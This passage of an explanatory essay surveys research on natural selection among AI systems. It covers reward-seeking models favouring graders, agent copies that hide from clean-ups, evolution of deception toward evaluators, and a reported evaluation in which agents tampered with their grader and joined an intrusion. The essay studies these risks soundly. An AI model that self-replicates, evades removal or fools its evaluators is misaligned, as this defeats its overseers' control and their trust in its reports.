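| Later in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Other tests make it unlikely that the whole trend comes from later models absorbing documents better. In 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during training. When the documents set users against developers without mentioning a grader, the results changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

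These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model the public used. The method also cannot be used to determine whether a model values reward for its own sake or pursues it to protect some other aim, which is the distinction that matters most for deceptive alignment.

Unlike humans, who ended up with aims other than the one evolution selected for, a reward-seeking model pursues exactly what training selects for, at the expense of what its designers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several aims that could do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to make the intended aim score nearly as well. One technique is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey.

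## What selection among AI systems would favour

Selection can also act on whole AI systems, because people copy some widely and abandon others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this would eventually make AI dangerous. He argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They differ, because many developers build many versions. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and methods. Some versions spread more than others, because companies and armies adopt whatever helps them compete.

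Hendrycks expected the most successful AI systems to take over human jobs, deceive people and gain power. He uses "selfish" to mean spreading at the expense of others, which requires no feelings or plans. A program that is hard to remove tends to outlast one that is easy to remove, whatever its designers intended. Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, in which efficient minds displace minds that enjoy life, rely on the same kind of competition.

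AI systems can evolve because they meet Lewontin's three conditions, but those conditions don't determine the direction of that evolution. Dogs also meet them, and thousands of years of breeding have made dogs tamer. The conditions don't imply greater complexity either, since a program may be hard to remove because it has elaborate defences or because it is small enough to escape notice.

### Breeders and ecosystems

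*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, examines when AI systems could begin to evolve. It defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In its breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and decide which systems to copy, as farmers do with cattle. In its ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the versions that survive and copy themselves best become common.

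Most evolutionary algorithms apply selection to programs from outside, as a breeder does with animals. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) contrasts them with Tierra and Avida, where selection arises from the programs' own copying. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, deception and manipulation in any ecosystem of self-copying AI, because such behaviour arises even in very simple systems such as Tierra, where parasites evolved.

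Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators could check to see whether an AI system is becoming evolvable:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification.
4. Rewards, sales or the ability to evade removal make some versions more common.
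5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers.

A model's capability does not determine how many of these five properties it has. Rana and Singh therefore want developers to record each system's ancestry and to ban agents from renting servers or deploying themselves without supervision.

Control over copying has to be nearly perfect, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in this way. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running on the internet, and 100 of them hide well. Each month a clean-up deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and the survivors double in number before the next one. The first clean-up leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and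 50 hidden ones. The second leaves about two ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones, so almost all the survivors are good at hiding.

Müller and colleagues also see a danger in breeding AI systems, because developers select for intelligence, which might help the systems escape. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and wool, which did not help the animals escape.

Some writers expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because an AI system can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit strong arms. AI can also improve by design rather than by chance mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another shortcut, in which a language model works out which abilities it needs to survive and finds existing code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated species.

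The winners would not necessarily be complex. Developers may select more capable and perhaps more elaborate systems, but selection in an ecosystem favours whatever spreads. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

### Whether today's AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Drawing on Godfrey-Smith's work, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and becomes less so as intelligent agents direct it. The design shortcuts that would make AI evolve quickly would therefore also make its evolution less like that of wild animals. They compare AI to domesticated species and argue that even in a ruthless market, buyers may prefer obedient, harmless products. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing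 without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, according to the website Human Progress, since most of them roam. Dogs are tame because when a dog attacks humans, people kill it or stop it from breeding. But some breeders have selected for aggression towards other animals. Domestication produces what breeders want, which is not always docility, and an army might likewise want an aggressive AI.

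In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection would work in computers as well as in living things, and finds it strange that it gets so little attention in debates about AI risk. But in a July 2026 letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger is. To their question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of wild selection, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems.

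Müller and colleagues answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong. Developers increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour because they do not understand how the systems work inside, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000.

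In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is reasonable, but one dangerous dog can do only limited harm, while a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems that can deceive people could gain leverage over them, and eventually the means to reproduce on their own. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on the result. By contrast, a moth's misleading wing markings affect how many offspring it leaves, even though the moth has no intentions either.

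Boudry's reply is weaker when developers use people's ratings to decide which models to train further or keep, because an answer that fools the raters can then affect later models. But the replication experiments show only that some systems can copy themselves, not that better copiers have become more common over many generations.

### Selection for usefulness

Another reason to doubt that AI will become selfish is that people choose it for what it does for them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves. Hunger, pain and the taste of bitter berries steer an animal away from choices that would kill it. An AI system has no such drives, and data-centre staff keep its power on. Heylighen concludes that selection makes AI submissive, or even sycophantic, rather than eager to dominate.

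Sycophancy can harm users. Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, and that people have become psychotic or killed themselves after such conversations. Selecting systems that please their users may therefore not produce systems that benefit them.

Heylighen's argument also assumes that people keep supplying whatever AI needs. If agents had to pay for their own servers, those that protected their income would last longer, and selection could begin to favour self-maintenance. Selection would favour complexity only if more complex agents earned enough to pay for their extra computing.

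### When AI systems design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models what might happen if AI systems designed their successors and people decided how much computing power each system's descendants received, which serves as the system's fitness. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program has a fixed set of probabilities of producing particular successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier program.

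In this model, a program's immediate fitness matters less in the long run than its ability to design fit descendants. Harris measures that ability with a "lineage exponent",

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t),

where Z(t) is the size of the lineage after t generations. The exponent is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. By the third generation B's is larger, and after ten it is 512 times its original size while A's is still three times. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

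Something similar happens in biology when a high fitness peak is so narrow that most offspring fall off it. In Harris's formula for two traits, a population on a peak with a fitness of 3 grows only 1.15-fold per generation if typical mutations are as large as the peak is wide. With the same mutations, a population on a peak with a fitness of 2 that is ten times wider grows 1.81-fold, so it outcompetes the first.

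In Harris's model, fitness can fall towards zero if each program can design only one successor and that successor is always worse. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that will only ever copy itself. Locked copies preserve each success even if later designs are worse.

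Under these assumptions, almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, which design nothing new. The theorem therefore describes the spread of good designs, not endless invention. Harris assumes, rather than proves, that programs can be unlimited in complexity. A short program does as well as a long one if they have the same fitness and their descendants have the same prospects.

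In the model, people could also select for deception without meaning to. Suppose a system's fitness is the sum of up to 10 points for real ability and up to 3 for fooling its evaluators. Only a system with the maximum for each can score 13, so under the same assumptions selection eventually maximises both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in those tests, but fooling people would no longer increase their fitness.

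This result depends on Harris's assumption that ability and deception evolve independently and that their contributions to fitness add up. If deception took resources away from useful work, or if evaluators often caught and deleted deceptive systems, the fittest system might be an honest one. As Harris acknowledges, high average fitness also doesn't ensure safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any response to what people or other systems do.

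### A simulated market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection among AI agents directly. Each population had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

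Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced its prompt with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. A language model made the alterations without any information about the market. The agents were not told the rules either, and had no memory or feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

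The researchers also ran a neutral version without money, in which they replaced two random agents each round with altered copies of other random agents. This showed the effect of the rewriting alone. They ran each version ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round to last | Average tokens, first round to last | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 to 94 per cent | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
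| Charge for tokens | 37 to 10 per cent | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38 to 67 per cent | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Charging agents for tokens made them use fewer tokens but left them almost useless. The model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents still averaged 160 tokens when the experiment ended, and they needed to use 100 or fewer to break even, so there was still pressure to write less.

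Accuracy and token use rose in the neutral version too. Chance could explain this, but the rewriting may also have tended to make prompts encourage more working. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. They exclude the rise in token use in the market with fines, which was not clearly larger than the rise in the neutral version.

This was a breeder scenario, since the researchers set the rules and did all the copying. It supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong, but not their prediction that AI will escape. Boudry thinks evolving selfish drives might take millions of rounds of selection. The experiment does not contradict this, but it shows that 25 rounds can be enough to produce unwanted behaviour without any drives.

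Neither market selected for complexity as such. Longer working spread only where it helped agents avoid fines, and selection may not have caused even that. Where nobody checked the answers, the simplest behaviour won. Real customers would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, so the result is more worrying for work that is hard to check, such as long-term advice.

### Whether helping people can be an advantage

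Even if AI systems depend on people, selection may not favour the systems that help people, because a healthier or richer society benefits every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses one way in which helping could still be an advantage. Copies of an AI model share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. If people are more likely to restore systems that have helped them, helping acts as insurance against such failures.

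In the model, a system that helps people gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to make copies. A shared failure happens with probability p in each cycle of training and use. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward helpfulness. A lineage can also restore some systems without people, and a is its ability to do so relative to people's. If people offer restoration but no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is

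f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the protection that unhelpful systems get anyway, through people's mistakes or their own ability to recover.

The table applies the formula to a failure in 2 per cent of cycles (p = 0.02) and a sacrifice of 10 per cent of resources (c = 0.10).

| Accuracy of people's choices (s) | Helpful share if AI cannot restore itself (a = 0) | Helpful share if AI has a tenth of people's ability (a = 0.1) |
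|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 15 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8 per cent | 0 |
| 85 per cent | 0 | 0 |

For helpfulness to survive at all, people's accuracy must exceed

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + a) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p].

In the example, this threshold is 85.5 per cent if AI cannot restore itself and 92.6 per cent if it has a tenth of people's ability. Above about a fifth, even perfect accuracy is not enough.

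Rewards in normal times are much more effective than rescue. Selection favours fully helpful lineages if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of a system's normal output of copies. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent would be enough. The shares in the table are low because they depend on rescue alone, so they do not show that selection must favour unhelpful AI.

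Lo and Zhao also explain how the advantage could disappear. If a lineage can protect itself with fewer resources by investing in its own recovery than by helping people, selection switches abruptly to favouring recovery. A growing AI population may also leave less human help for each system. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still enjoy much of the benefit, so careful judging may die out too. Even if some helpfulness persists, it may not be enough for people to survive alongside AI.

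Punishing unhelpful systems works only up to a point, because very strong penalties can make it more advantageous to merely look helpful or to evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation involving about 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation shows that agents can evade control, but not that the evasive ones left more descendants.

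The model contains no measure of complexity. Helping people is an extra activity that lineages keep when it protects them and lose when it does not, much as microbes lose genes for functions that their neighbours perform. The model also assumes that people can tell in most cases which systems have helped them. Harris's result on deception is a reason to doubt this.

### Humans and AI as a single individual

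Selection might also act on humans and AI as a single unit. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence could integrate the two enough for this to happen. This would resemble earlier major evolutionary transitions, such as the one in which bacteria became mitochondria.

Dependence would not be enough, because the combined units would also have to reproduce, with offspring that resemble their parents. Rainey suggested in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this could happen if parents' AI were copied to their children's devices. Families whose AI helped them raise more children would then pass on both their genes and their AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes transitions in which a lineage incorporates something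 it produced itself, instead of merging with a separate lineage. AI could fit this, since people made it.

Children now mostly use whatever AI products are available, so their AI need not resemble their parents', just as gut microbes picked up from a shared pool need not resemble the parents' microbes. AI also changes much faster than people do. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 cycles of training and use fit into one human generation. Selection among AI systems could therefore favour traits that harm the combined unit long before selection among families could respond, just as selection among cells in a body can favour cancer.

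Rainey's proposal comes closest to predicting greater structural complexity, because a successful transition would add a level of nesting. But the parts of the new individual could become simpler, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes.

### Whether small, cheap systems could win

A large AI system can do more than a small one, but each copy needs more hardware. Suppose a large system runs on eight processors and earns four times as much as a small one that runs on one. The small system then earns twice as much per processor. If its earnings let its lineage double its processors every month, the large system's lineage can expand by only 50% a month. If both lineages started with the same number of processors, the small system's would have about 32 times as many after a year. The large system's lineage would grow faster only if each copy earned more than eight times as much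 as a small one.

Being a good copier does not guarantee that a lineage can become complex. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of these could evolve, but some could not. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) reports that such programs fell into two classes. One readily evolved better copying but was poor at evolving new abilities, and the other showed the reverse. If selection first favours the fastest copiers, it may favour lineages with little capacity to evolve new abilities.

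Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, but a commenter on Boudry's website points out that they have not taken over the internet. Security companies keep adapting to them. LaBar and colleagues cite computer viruses as replicators that do not seem to evolve. Human programmers write most new versions, since random changes seldom leave a program working. A worm that used a language model to rewrite its code might not have this limitation.

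Such a worm could use a language model running on someone else's computer instead of containing its own, much as Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' copying code. A very simple system could then spread by exploiting a complex one, but it would still depend on the complex one.

Boudry takes some comfort from the fact that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that needs people to recover from failures likewise cannot drive humans to extinction, because as the human population shrinks, AI becomes more vulnerable and therefore rarer. That protection disappears once AI can sustain its growth without human help.
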